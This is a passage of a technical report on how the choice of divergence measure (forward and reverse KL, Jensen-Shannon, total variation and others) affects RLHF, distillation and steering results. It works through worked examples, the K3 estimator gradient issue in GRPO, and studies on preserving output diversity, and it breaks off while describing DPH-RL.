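# How the choice of divergence measure shapes conclusions in alignment research

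## The distance measures and what each one penalizes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training the model or altering its internals changes this probability distribution. Researchers measure the size of the change with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Different divergences can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. The choice of divergence comes up in four kinds of work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

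In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model is trained to score highly on a reward function that stands in for human judgment. The objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a teacher model, which is often larger. Training minimizes the divergence between student and teacher.

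Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, typically by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Researchers measure the side effects by the distance between the steered and unsteered models on text where nothing should change. Ablation removes one component's internal signal, and activation patching replaces that signal with the one from another input. Researchers score the component's contribution by the distance between the outputs of the intact and altered models.

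In RLHF and distillation, the choice of divergence can change the model that training produces. In steering and ablation, the divergence usually only measures a change already made to the model, but the choice can still alter the published finding. All four compare a fixed distribution P (the reference policy, the teacher or the unmodified model) with a changed distribution Q (the trained, student, steered or ablated model).

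### Forward and reverse KL

The most common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and since an average has to run under one distribution or the other, KL comes in two directions:

Forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

The sums run over all tokens x, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Forward KL is large when the changed model stops producing tokens that the fixed model produces. If Q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under P, forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL is large when the changed model produces tokens that the fixed model hardly ever produces. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, likewise describes forward KL as penalizing a policy for giving too little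 probability to what the reference supports, and reverse KL as discouraging text that is unlikely under the reference.

The direction of the KL divergence also determines which model's text a researcher needs. Reverse KL is an average over samples from the model in training, which researchers call on-policy text. An unbiased estimate of the forward KL gradient requires samples from the reference policy, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out. That paper deals with offline training, where the reference policy generates all the training text in advance, and it adopts forward KL because it can be computed from that text. Researchers often choose a direction for this kind of convenience before considering what it penalizes.

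In this report, "forward" means averaged under the distribution that stays fixed. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) follows the same rule, as do most papers that train or distil language models. But papers differ in which distribution they hold fixed, so the same name can refer to different quantities. *CPGD* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning method, measures its "forward KL" from the policy of the previous update rather than the reference policy. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) measures from a target distribution that already includes the reward. For RLHF, the target is proportional to P(x)·exp(r(x)/β), where P is the reference policy, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty.

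Maximizing the reward minus β times the reverse KL to the reference policy is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the target. Forward KL has no such equivalence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient of a reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. In a reinforcement learning paper, "forward KL" may therefore refer to a penalty or an objective, and readers can tell which only from the formula.

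### Jensen-Shannon, total variation, chi-squared and Wasserstein

Both directions of KL belong to a family called the f-divergences. Each member takes the ratio Q(x)/P(x), applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result under P:

D_f(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) f(Q(x)/P(x))

The formula gives forward KL when f(t) = −ln t and reverse KL when f(t) = t ln t. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual reverse KL penalty in the RLHF objective with an arbitrary f-divergence.

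The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each distribution with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and compares P and Q with their midpoint. The midpoint gives each token at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 2 and JS never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. If Q gives zero probability to a token that P can produce, the penalty is finite under JS but infinite under forward KL. A generalized form puts a weight λ on P and 1 − λ on Q, both in the mixture and in the sum. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows how this form connects the two KL directions. The generalized divergence shrinks to zero as λ approaches 0 or 1, but dividing it by λ gives forward KL in the limit as λ goes to 0, and dividing it by 1 − λ gives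 reverse KL in the limit as λ goes to 1.

The generator functions that Go et al. and Wu et al. list for JS omit the factor of one half, so their JS is twice the one defined above and has a maximum of 2 ln 2. The difference doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when copying a penalty weight or threshold from one paper to another.

Total variation (TV) is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

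Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If TV is 0.1, the probability of any yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether the next token begins a refusal, differs by at most ten percentage points. TV measures absolute differences rather than ratios, so a fall from 0.01 to zero counts as much as a fall from 0.51 to 0.50.

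The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared relative change under the fixed distribution:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) [(Q(x) − P(x))/P(x)]² = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]²/P(x)

Chi-squared divergence divides by P(x), so it heavily penalizes outcomes that are rare under P but common under Q. Suppose that one of two possible outputs has probability 0.001 under P and 0.5 under Q. Reverse KL is then about 2.8 nats and chi-squared is about 249. If the output's probability under P were 0.0001 instead, reverse KL would rise to only about 3.9 nats, while chi-squared would rise tenfold to about 2,499.

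The Wasserstein distance lies outside the family. It treats probability as a material that has to move from one distribution to the other, at a stated cost c(x, y) for each unit that travels from outcome x to outcome y:

W(P, Q) = min Σ γ(x, y) c(x, y)

Here γ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans that turn P into Q. Unlike an f-divergence, a Wasserstein distance depends on how similar the outcomes are to one another. *Measuring Distribution Distances* (Fuge, 2025), a university textbook chapter, explains that when two distributions on a line do not overlap, JS is at its maximum however far apart they are, while a Wasserstein distance still reflects the size of the gap. Tokens, unlike numbers on a line, have no natural distance between them, so a researcher has to choose the costs. If every cost between different tokens is 1, the Wasserstein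 distance equals TV.

### A three-token example

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to make these measures disagree. Let the fixed model have P = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and consider two changed models:

A = (0.90, 0.09999, 0.00001)

B = (0.80, 0.19, 0.01)

Model A reduces the third token's probability by a factor of a thousand and adds the lost probability to the second token. Model B moves ten percentage points of probability from the first token to the second and leaves the third unchanged.

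| Measure | P to A | P to B | Further from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.060 | 0.039 | A |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | 0.048 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0036 | 0.0106 | B |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.100 | B |
| Chi-squared | 0.011 | 0.122 | B |
| Wasserstein, every cost 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | B |
| Wasserstein, cost 0.05 between tokens 1 and 2, otherwise 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | A |

The forward KL of A has two nonzero terms. The second token contributes 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.09999), or −0.0095, and the third contributes 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00001), or 0.0691. The positive total comes entirely from the thousandfold drop in the probability of a token that P produces one time in a hundred. Reverse KL weights the same thousandfold ratio by 0.00001, because model A hardly ever produces the token, so this term is about −0.00007 and the deletion barely affects the total.

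This insensitivity also affects training. A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and training adjusts the logits along the gradient of the objective. Amos gives the gradient for the logit of token x as Q(x) − P(x) under forward KL and Q(x) × [ln(Q(x)/P(x)) − KL(Q‖P)] under reverse KL. For the third token of model A, these come to −0.00999 and −0.00007. Both push the token back up, but the forward KL gradient is more than 140 times as large. If P and A are swapped, so that the changed model has taken up a token the fixed model almost never uses, the reverse KL gradient is larger, at 0.068 compared with 0.010 for forward KL.

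Which ranking is more useful depends on what the tokens mean and what the researcher cares about. If the third token begins a warning that the original model gives in one answer out of a hundred, a safety researcher will probably care more about A. If the researcher cares about what users see on a typical day, B has changed ten times as much. But if the first two tokens are near-synonyms, such as "big" and "large", B's change may not matter to anyone.

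The two Wasserstein rows reflect that last possibility. Getting from P to A means moving 0.00999 of probability from the third token to the second, a distance of 1, for a total of about 0.010. Getting from P to B means moving 0.10 between the synonyms, a distance of 0.05, for a total of 0.005. If the distance between the synonyms were above roughly 0.1, B would be farther from P than A is. A Wasserstein result therefore depends partly on the distances someone chose between tokens, which is a strength if those distances capture meaning and a weakness if they do not.

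### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Papers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering" or "mode-covering", where a mode is a peak of a distribution. These labels come from a standard exercise in which the target has two peaks and the model is a single Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width.

In Fuge's version, the target has peaks at −2.5 and 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, which hold 35% and 65% of the probability. Under forward KL, the best Gaussian always matches the target's mean and variance, so here it has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. It covers both peaks but is highest between them, at a point where its density is about 26 times the target's. Under reverse KL, a narrow Gaussian centred on the larger peak fits much better than this wide one, even though it leaves out the other peak.

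The two directions of KL rank these candidates in opposite order, by wide margins. The wide Gaussian has a forward KL of about 0.76 and a reverse KL of about 2.3, while the narrow one has a forward KL of about 11.5 and a reverse KL of about 0.43. The narrow curve's forward KL is high because the curve misses 35% of the target. Its reverse KL is low because it depends only on the region where the curve lies. The target there is 0.65 times as high as the curve, and ln(1/0.65) is 0.43.

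The exercise depends on a model that is too simple for its target. One bell curve cannot have two peaks, so it must fit the target imperfectly, and the choice of divergence determines how. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a flexible model that had a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, and both directions of KL then recovered the target well, including its peaks. Go and colleagues explain that if the model family contains the target, every divergence reaches its minimum of zero there. If it does not, the best model can depend strongly on the divergence. They add that even when the optimum is the same, different divergences produce different loss surfaces, and some may make a good solution easier to find.

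Zucchet and Linderman consider the Gaussian exercise an imperfect proxy for language models, so they use a small network instead. Their student maps random vectors, each representing a context, to probabilities over 64 tokens. The number of contexts controls how hard the teacher is to imitate. When there are few, the student closely matches the teacher under every divergence they try. When there are too many for a close match, students trained with different divergences differ from one another, most visibly in entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities.

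The labels suit a small student imitating a much larger teacher better than they suit a model in reinforcement learning. The student, like the bell curve fitted to two peaks, can't fully match its target. The reinforcement learning model starts out identical to its reference policy and the reward moves it away, so the labels are much less useful for predicting which answers it will keep giving.

### Small changes and large ones

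When P and Q are close, most of these measures are the same measure up to a constant. Write the ratio Q(x)/P(x) as 1 + u(x), with u small, and expand f around 1:

f(1 + u) ≈ f′(1) u + ½ f″(1) u²

The average of u under P is zero, because P and Q both sum to one, and the linear term disappears. The average of u² under P is the chi-squared divergence. Hence

D_f(Q‖P) ≈ ½ f″(1) χ²(Q‖P)

for every f that is smooth at 1. Both directions of KL have f″(1) = 1 and come to half of chi-squared. JS comes to one eighth of it. In training, the weight on the penalty absorbs such constants: a JS penalty with weight 4 acts like a KL penalty with weight 1 as long as all the changes stay small.

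Once scaled, the measures give nearly the same value for C = (0.89, 0.10, 0.01), a smaller version of model B that moves one percentage point where B moved ten. Its forward KL is 0.00057, its reverse KL 0.00059, half its chi-squared 0.00061, and four times its JS 0.00058. For B, the corresponding values are 0.039, 0.048, 0.061 and 0.042, so the highest is already more than 50% larger than the lowest.

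Total variation is the exception, because its f has a kink at 1 and so no second derivative there. From B to C, TV falls by a factor of 10, in proportion to the change, while chi-squared falls by a factor of 100. A TV penalty therefore discourages even the first small step away from the reference, which a smooth penalty barely penalizes.

Some papers rely on this agreement to treat the choice of direction as secondary. *CPGD* reports that the gradients of the two KL directions differ little while the ratio between new and old policy stays near 1, as it usually does from one update to the next. It chooses forward KL for practical reasons. The argument from similar gradients is sound for consecutive updates, which are close by design. It is weaker for the distance to the reference policy at the end of a long training run, after thousands of updates have added up.

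The expansion requires the relative change to be small on every token, as Zucchet and Linderman stress, and a small average KL does not guarantee this. Models A and C each move one percentage point of probability, and their TV from P is the same to three decimals. The two KL directions agree to within 4% for C, but for A the forward KL is nearly six times the reverse KL, because A took the probability from a rare token, whose own probability fell by a factor of a thousand. A language model's vocabulary consists mostly of rare tokens, so the measures can disagree even on a change that looks negligible on average.

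Very small divergences are also hard to compute accurately. The forward KL of C is the difference between two terms, 0.01006 and 0.00948, each more than sixteen times larger than the result. Amos shows that as two distributions approach each other, rounding errors in such terms can exceed the remaining divergence, even in 32-bit arithmetic, and lower-precision formats make the errors worse. His examples cover only the arithmetic and don't measure effects on training, but they are a reason for caution when a steering or ablation study reports a tiny KL as evidence that nothing changed.

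For larger changes, inequalities take over from approximations. The best known is Pinsker's inequality, which holds for either direction of KL:

KL ≥ 2 TV², or equivalently TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL is 0.02 nats, no event has changed in probability by more than 0.1. For model B, the forward KL is 0.039, so TV can be at most 0.139. The actual TV is 0.100.

A small TV does not guarantee a small KL. If model A cut the third token's probability further, from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, its forward KL would rise from 0.060 to 0.129 while its TV stayed at 0.010. If the probability fell to zero, the forward KL would be infinite and the TV would barely change, so a low TV alone does not show whether a rare behaviour has disappeared. A small KL in one direction also does not bound the KL in the other. Reverse KL never exceeds ln(1 + χ²), so a small chi-squared implies a small reverse KL and, by Pinsker's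 inequality, a small TV.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Everything so far concerns one next-token distribution. Alignment researchers usually care about whole answers, and KL has a property that links the two levels exactly. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the KL between two models' distributions over whole texts splits into token-level terms:

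KL(Q‖P) over texts = average, over texts from Q, of Σₜ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)

Reverse KL between two models' distributions over whole texts, KL(Q‖P), equals the sum over positions t of the average KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ), where the average is over texts sampled from Q. Qₜ and Pₜ are the two models' next-token distributions at position t, given the same preceding text. This identity is the chain rule for KL. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), follows the same rule with P and Q exchanged, so the average is over texts sampled from P. Total variation (TV) has no such identity, and the sum of its average token-level values is only an upper bound on the TV between the distributions over whole texts.

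A KL value means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or for the whole text, because small per-token values add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer comes to 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of about 2.2 on TV, which is uninformative because TV cannot exceed 1. Two models can be nearly indistinguishable at each token and still write recognizably different answers.

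The chain rule also determines which model the preceding text is sampled from, which is the fixed model for forward KL and the changed model for reverse KL. Suppose the fixed model opens an answer with a certain token 1% of the time and the changed model does so 50% of the time. Suppose also that their distributions over the second token differ by 1 nat in both directions of KL after that opening token, and are identical after any other. The second position then adds 0.01 nats to the forward KL over texts and 0.5 nats to the reverse KL, only because the changed model produces that opening token 50 times as often.

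Zucchet and Linderman argue that the choice of divergence and the source of the text are better kept separate, but an objective for whole texts ties them together. Reverse KL over texts requires text from the student, and forward KL over texts requires text from the teacher. An objective written at the token level from the start can combine any divergence with any source of text, such as forward KL with answers the student wrote. Such a combination is legitimate, but its value is no longer the KL between the two distributions over texts. The sampling constraint also applies in reinforcement learning. *CPGD* trains on text from the old policy, so its forward KL splits cleanly into token terms, while the reverse direction would need importance weights to correct for text written by the wrong model.

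Training may not follow the text-level gradient even when the token-level and text-level values are equal. With reverse KL on the student's own text, each token the student generates adds its own term to the sum and also changes which contexts the student encounters afterwards. Zucchet and Linderman explain that most implementations treat the sampled text as given and ignore the second effect, because estimating it is noisy and takes a lot of compute. The student then learns to match the teacher in the contexts it reaches, but is not trained to steer towards contexts where matching is easier. Two training runs can therefore use the same divergence in the same direction, and even report the same value, while optimizing different objectives.

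## How a reverse KL penalty can act as a forward KL penalty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Many teams use it to train models on mathematics and programming. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A KL penalty with weight β keeps the model near its reference policy.

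Papers and software manuals describe this penalty as reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), where Q is the model in training and P is the reference policy. In GRPO's original form, the computed penalty does average to reverse KL, but the gradient that updates the model is that of forward KL at each token.

### Two estimators of reverse KL

Computing reverse KL exactly over whole answers would mean summing over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. An exact sum at each position is possible, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) points out that it takes a lot of memory, because the program has to keep a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Most training programs therefore estimate the penalty from the tokens the model sampled.

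The usual estimators come from a 2020 blog post by the researcher John Schulman. For a sampled token x, let r = P(x)/Q(x). Then:

K1 = −ln r = ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

Reverse KL is the mean of K1 under Q. Single values of K1 can be far from that mean, and they are negative whenever the reference policy gives the sampled token a higher probability than the model does. K3 adds r − 1 to K1 to reduce this variation. The mean of r under Q is Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) = 1, so r − 1 averages to zero and K3 has the same mean as K1. K3 is also never negative.

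These are good reasons to use K3 for measuring KL. Kezhao Liu suggests that GRPO's designers may have chosen it for them and overlooked its different role as a loss, the quantity that training differentiates and minimizes.

### From the estimate to the gradient

The mean of any estimator k(x) is Σ Q(x)k(x), and both factors can change with the model's parameters. The product rule gives two sums:

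∇ Σ Q(x) k(x) = Σ Q(x) ∇k(x) + Σ Q(x) k(x) ∇ln Q(x)

The sum with ∇k(x) accounts for changes in the estimate for a given token, and the sum with ∇ln Q(x) accounts for changes in how often the model samples that token. Which sum a program computes depends on where the programmer puts the estimate.

If the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and computes only the sum with ∇k(x). If the program instead subtracts the estimate from the reward, training treats it as a fixed score and makes the sampled text more or less likely according to that score, which yields only the sum with ∇ln Q(x). Early RLHF systems put the penalty in the reward, and GRPO popularized putting it in the loss.

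For K1 in the loss, ∇k(x) is ∇ln Q(x), whose mean is zero:

Σ Q(x) ∇ln Q(x) = Σ ∇Q(x) = ∇1 = 0

Using K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference policy. The entire gradient of reverse KL comes from the other sum, so using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

For K3 in the loss, ∇k(x) is (1 − r)∇ln Q(x). The part with the 1 averages to zero, as before, which leaves:

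−Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] ∇ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ∇ln Q(x) = ∇KL(P‖Q)

The factor Q(x) cancels, so the average is now taken under P, and the result is the gradient of forward KL. Because the two sums add up to the gradient of reverse KL, putting K3 in the reward gives ∇KL(Q‖P) − ∇KL(P‖Q), which penalizes reverse KL and rewards forward KL.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) identified these errors in open-source projects and published pseudocode. Tang and Munos call the regularizing effect of K3 in the loss "incidental" because it comes entirely from the optional term r − 1. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged but scales the gradient by λ. With λ = 0, K3 becomes K1 and the penalty disappears. Tang and Munos also swap the names used here, so their "reverse KL" is KL(P‖Q).

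### A check with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1). The ratio r is 0.556 for a and 5 for b. K1 is then 0.588 for a and −1.609 for b, and K3 is 0.143 for a and 2.391 for b. Weighted by Q, both estimators average to the reverse KL, 0.368. The forward KL is 0.511.

The derivative of ln Q with respect to the logit of a is 0.1 for a and −0.9 for b. With K1 in the loss, the mean gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. With K3 in the loss, each derivative is multiplied by 1 − r, which is 0.444 for a and −4 for b, so the mean gradient is 0.9 × 0.444 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.400. The exact gradients are 0.198 for reverse KL and 0.400 for forward KL.

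The table also includes K2 = ½(ln r)², another of Schulman's estimators.

| Estimator | Mean value | Mean gradient, in the loss | Mean gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| K2 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| K3 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

K2 is a biased estimate of reverse KL, but it gives the correct reverse KL gradient when used as a loss. So an estimator's accuracy does not reliably predict how it will behave as a loss.

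The gradient for K3 in the reward is negative, so the penalty pushes the model away from its reference policy. Token b is already rarer than it is under the reference policy, and K3 penalises it by 2.391 each time it appears, so training makes it rarer still. K1, by contrast, is negative for b, so it acts as a bonus for producing that token. With two tokens, K3 in the reward pushes the model away from the reference policy whenever training has raised the probability of the token that the reference policy already favoured.

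### Whether the difference matters

Reverse and forward KL penalties lead to different models when there is a reward, although without one, either would lead the model back to its reference policy. Suppose a question has one correct answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.1. At the optimum under reverse KL, the wrong answer keeps a probability of about 0.005%. Under forward KL, it keeps about 4.8%, roughly a thousand times as much. Tang and Munos confirmed in a simulation with 100 possible outputs that using K3 in the loss converges to the forward KL optimum.

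In a language model, K3 in the loss acts as a forward KL penalty on each next-token distribution, in contexts that the trained model generated. Tang and Munos note that its gradient therefore does not match the gradient of either the forward or the reverse KL between whole-text distributions.

They found that the choice of gradient had little practical effect when the model stayed close to its reference policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with either K3 in the loss or a correct token-level gradient. Across penalty weights, the two methods reached similar training rewards at similar distances from the reference policy. This fits the small-change approximation, in which the two directions of KL nearly agree.

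The methods gave different results when Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, where Q starts far from P. The correct gradient steadily lowered reverse KL, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Because reverse KL was also the evaluation metric, the experiment shows that K3 in the loss fails to minimize reverse KL, but not that it produces a worse student.

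### Four configurations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how the choice affects finished models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems with K1 or K3, in the reward or in the loss, at penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. To isolate the KL term, they used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which is simpler than GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. The final evaluations used three random seeds.

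Using K1 in the loss made training unstable for both models. Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some weights, but the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether 0.1 was among them. When its training was stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected because the K1 term's gradient averages to zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise in this term caused the instability.

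Using K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight, for both models. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the high bias and variance of its gradient. The two-token example suggests a more specific reason, because in that example the penalty drives the model away from the policy it is supposed to stay near.

The remaining two configurations trained stably, and K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at a weight of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6.21% on two in-domain mathematics tests and 19.06% on three out-of-domain tests, which covered college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the improvement was larger in domain (15.94%) than out of domain (3.65%). The same ranking for both models is good evidence that the configuration matters, but where it matters most differed between them.

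The gains are harder to attribute to the direction of KL because K1 in the reward also makes each token's update depend on the divergence of the tokens that follow, while a penalty in the loss, such as K3, does not. Testing K2 in the loss would have separated the two explanations, since its gradient is that of reverse KL without the later tokens' contribution, but Shah and colleagues did not include it in their study.

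The strength of the penalty may be another cause. The same β can produce different pulls, and in the two-token example forward KL pulls twice as hard as reverse KL. Both stable configurations performed better at lower weights, so K3 in the loss may have performed worse partly because it restrained the model more. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal distances from the reference policy. They saw almost no gap, but they measured training rewards, not performance on new tasks.

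As a control, Shah and colleagues put K3 in both the reward and the loss, so that the two sums together give the correct gradient (0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198 in the example). After 150 steps on Qwen at a weight of 0.1, this version beat the one with K3 only in the loss and had the best out-of-domain scores of all, so K3 did no harm once its gradient was correct.

Shah and colleagues also measured how the two stable configurations changed the model. Forward KL stayed lower with K3 in the loss, as expected from the derivation, and entropy stayed lower with K1 in the reward. They say that neither measurement directly explains the difference in performance.

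In a further experiment on code reasoning, training without any KL penalty performed best, so the earlier results don't show that a penalty is worth having. But asynchronous training, in which the model learns from text that an older version of it wrote, was unstable without a penalty. Either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it.

### Disagreement over the remedy

Two papers from 2026 accept the gradient analysis but reject the recommendation to put K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that putting K1 in the reward within GRPO made training collapse for all three Qwen3 models tested (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters).

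The likely reason is that GRPO, unlike RLOO, divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group is correct, only the KL penalty makes their rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so even a tiny penalty has a full-sized effect on the update. Shah and colleagues' result may therefore hold for RLOO but not for GRPO, without either experiment being wrong.

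*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* addresses this by normalizing the rewards before subtracting, for each token, β times the sum of K1 from that token to the end of the answer. The paper measures performance by pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. By this measure, the method beat the usual KL term in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks with the 30-billion-parameter model, but on only two with the 4-billion-parameter model.

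The same paper also comes closest to isolating the effect of KL direction. With the K3 estimator and an otherwise unchanged method, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks. The comparison used only the smallest model, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Zhang and Ba disagree about the later tokens, arguing that in long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards, it does not help to penalize a token for the tokens that follow it. They think the KL term belongs in the loss, applied one token at a time. They still want the gradient corrected, and list several estimators with both the right mean and the right gradient. The dispute is about whether a token's penalty should include later tokens, which is a separate choice from the direction of KL.

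### Corrections in training software

DeepSeek has since changed the term in its own version of GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the correction, which multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that sampled it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* gives the same formula. Before the model has changed, the ratio is 1 and the value of K3 stays the same. But the ratio has a gradient of its own, ∇ln Q(x), and this restores the missing sum:

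(1 − r)∇ln Q(x) + (r − 1 − ln r)∇ln Q(x) = −ln r ∇ln Q(x)

The terms in r cancel and leave the gradient of K2, which is correct for reverse KL at each token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) presents the correction as a way to stabilize training. The original K3 gradient gives a very large weight to a sampled token that is much rarer under the model than under the reference policy. For a token that has become a thousand times rarer, the correction reduces the multiplier from 999 to 6.9. It still leaves out the effect on later tokens. DeepSeek also found that some domains, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none.

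*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that do not write text strictly from left to right. It replaces K3 with K2 because the exponential in K3 becomes unstable when applied to whole sequences.

Open-source libraries now offer corrections, but users may have to select them. According to a note in the source code of verl, a widely used training library, the expected gradients of K1 and K3 are not the gradient of KL. The library now has an option, "k3+", that reports the value of K3 and trains with the gradient of K2, but plain "k3" is still available.

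Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL library, labels the K3 formula in the loss KL(Q‖P). Bias correction is off by default, and so is the whole penalty, since its default weight β is 0. The documentation also gives 0.001 as the weight used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. That is one-fiftieth of the lowest weight in Shah and colleagues' main experiments, so the gaps they measured may not carry over to runs with such a small penalty.

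A paper's description of its penalty as reverse KL therefore does not establish which divergence shaped the model. Training curves do not show this either, because K3's value accurately estimates reverse KL even while its gradient follows forward KL. A reader has to check the code for the estimator, its place in the reward or the loss, any correcting ratio, and whether β was above zero. This matters for experiments on whether forward KL preserves diversity, because an uncorrected K3 baseline would already be a forward KL penalty. The problem extends to distillation, where the code and text of at least one paper give different directions for the KL.

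## Whether forward KL preserves diversity in reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a model usually solves more problems on the first attempt (pass@1). Given 16 or 64 attempts (pass@16 or pass@64), it often solves no more than the starting model, and sometimes fewer. The usual interpretation is that training has narrowed the model to fewer ways of solving each problem.

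One explanation for the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL penalty. Reverse KL penalizes a model only slightly when it stops producing something the reference policy produces, so the model could settle on one kind of solution and lose the others. Forward KL penalizes this heavily, and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a compromise between the two. Advocates of this explanation expect either forward KL or JS to keep the answers varied.

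Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, tested the idea in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. DPO works because the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty reveals the reward it was optimizing. Wang and colleagues extended this to other f-divergences. If Q* is the optimal policy and P the reference policy, the reward of an answer y is

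R(y) = β f′(Q*(y)/P(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers. The formula covers KL in both directions and JS, but not total variation or chi-squared. The resulting method is called f-DPO.

One experiment trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. Reverse KL gave an alignment accuracy of 67.19% and an entropy of 12.25, JS gave 66.80% and 12.31, and forward KL gave 54.30% and 13.01. JS therefore differed little from reverse KL in either accuracy or variety. If accuracy has its usual meaning in DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favours the preferred answer, guessing would score 50%, so the forward KL model had learned little from the preferences and may have stayed varied simply because it changed less.

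### Rehearsing problems the model has mastered

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. They call reverse KL a primary cause of the lost diversity and propose a replacement, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL). In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a dataset of questions that a model answers by writing SQL database queries.

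Before training, the reference policy generates eight answers to each prompt. For Llama, a prompt counts as mastered if at least six are correct, which splits the Bird training set into 2,248 mastered and 6,710 unmastered prompts. The reference policy then generates one more answer to each mastered prompt. Li and colleagues store this answer if it is correct, and otherwise discard the prompt or move it to the unmastered set.

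On unmastered prompts, the model writes new answers and learns from their rewards, with no divergence penalty. On mastered prompts, it only minimizes a divergence from the reference policy, computed on the stored answers. The total loss is the reward loss plus η times the divergence loss. Each step uses 2,048 new answers and 256 stored ones.

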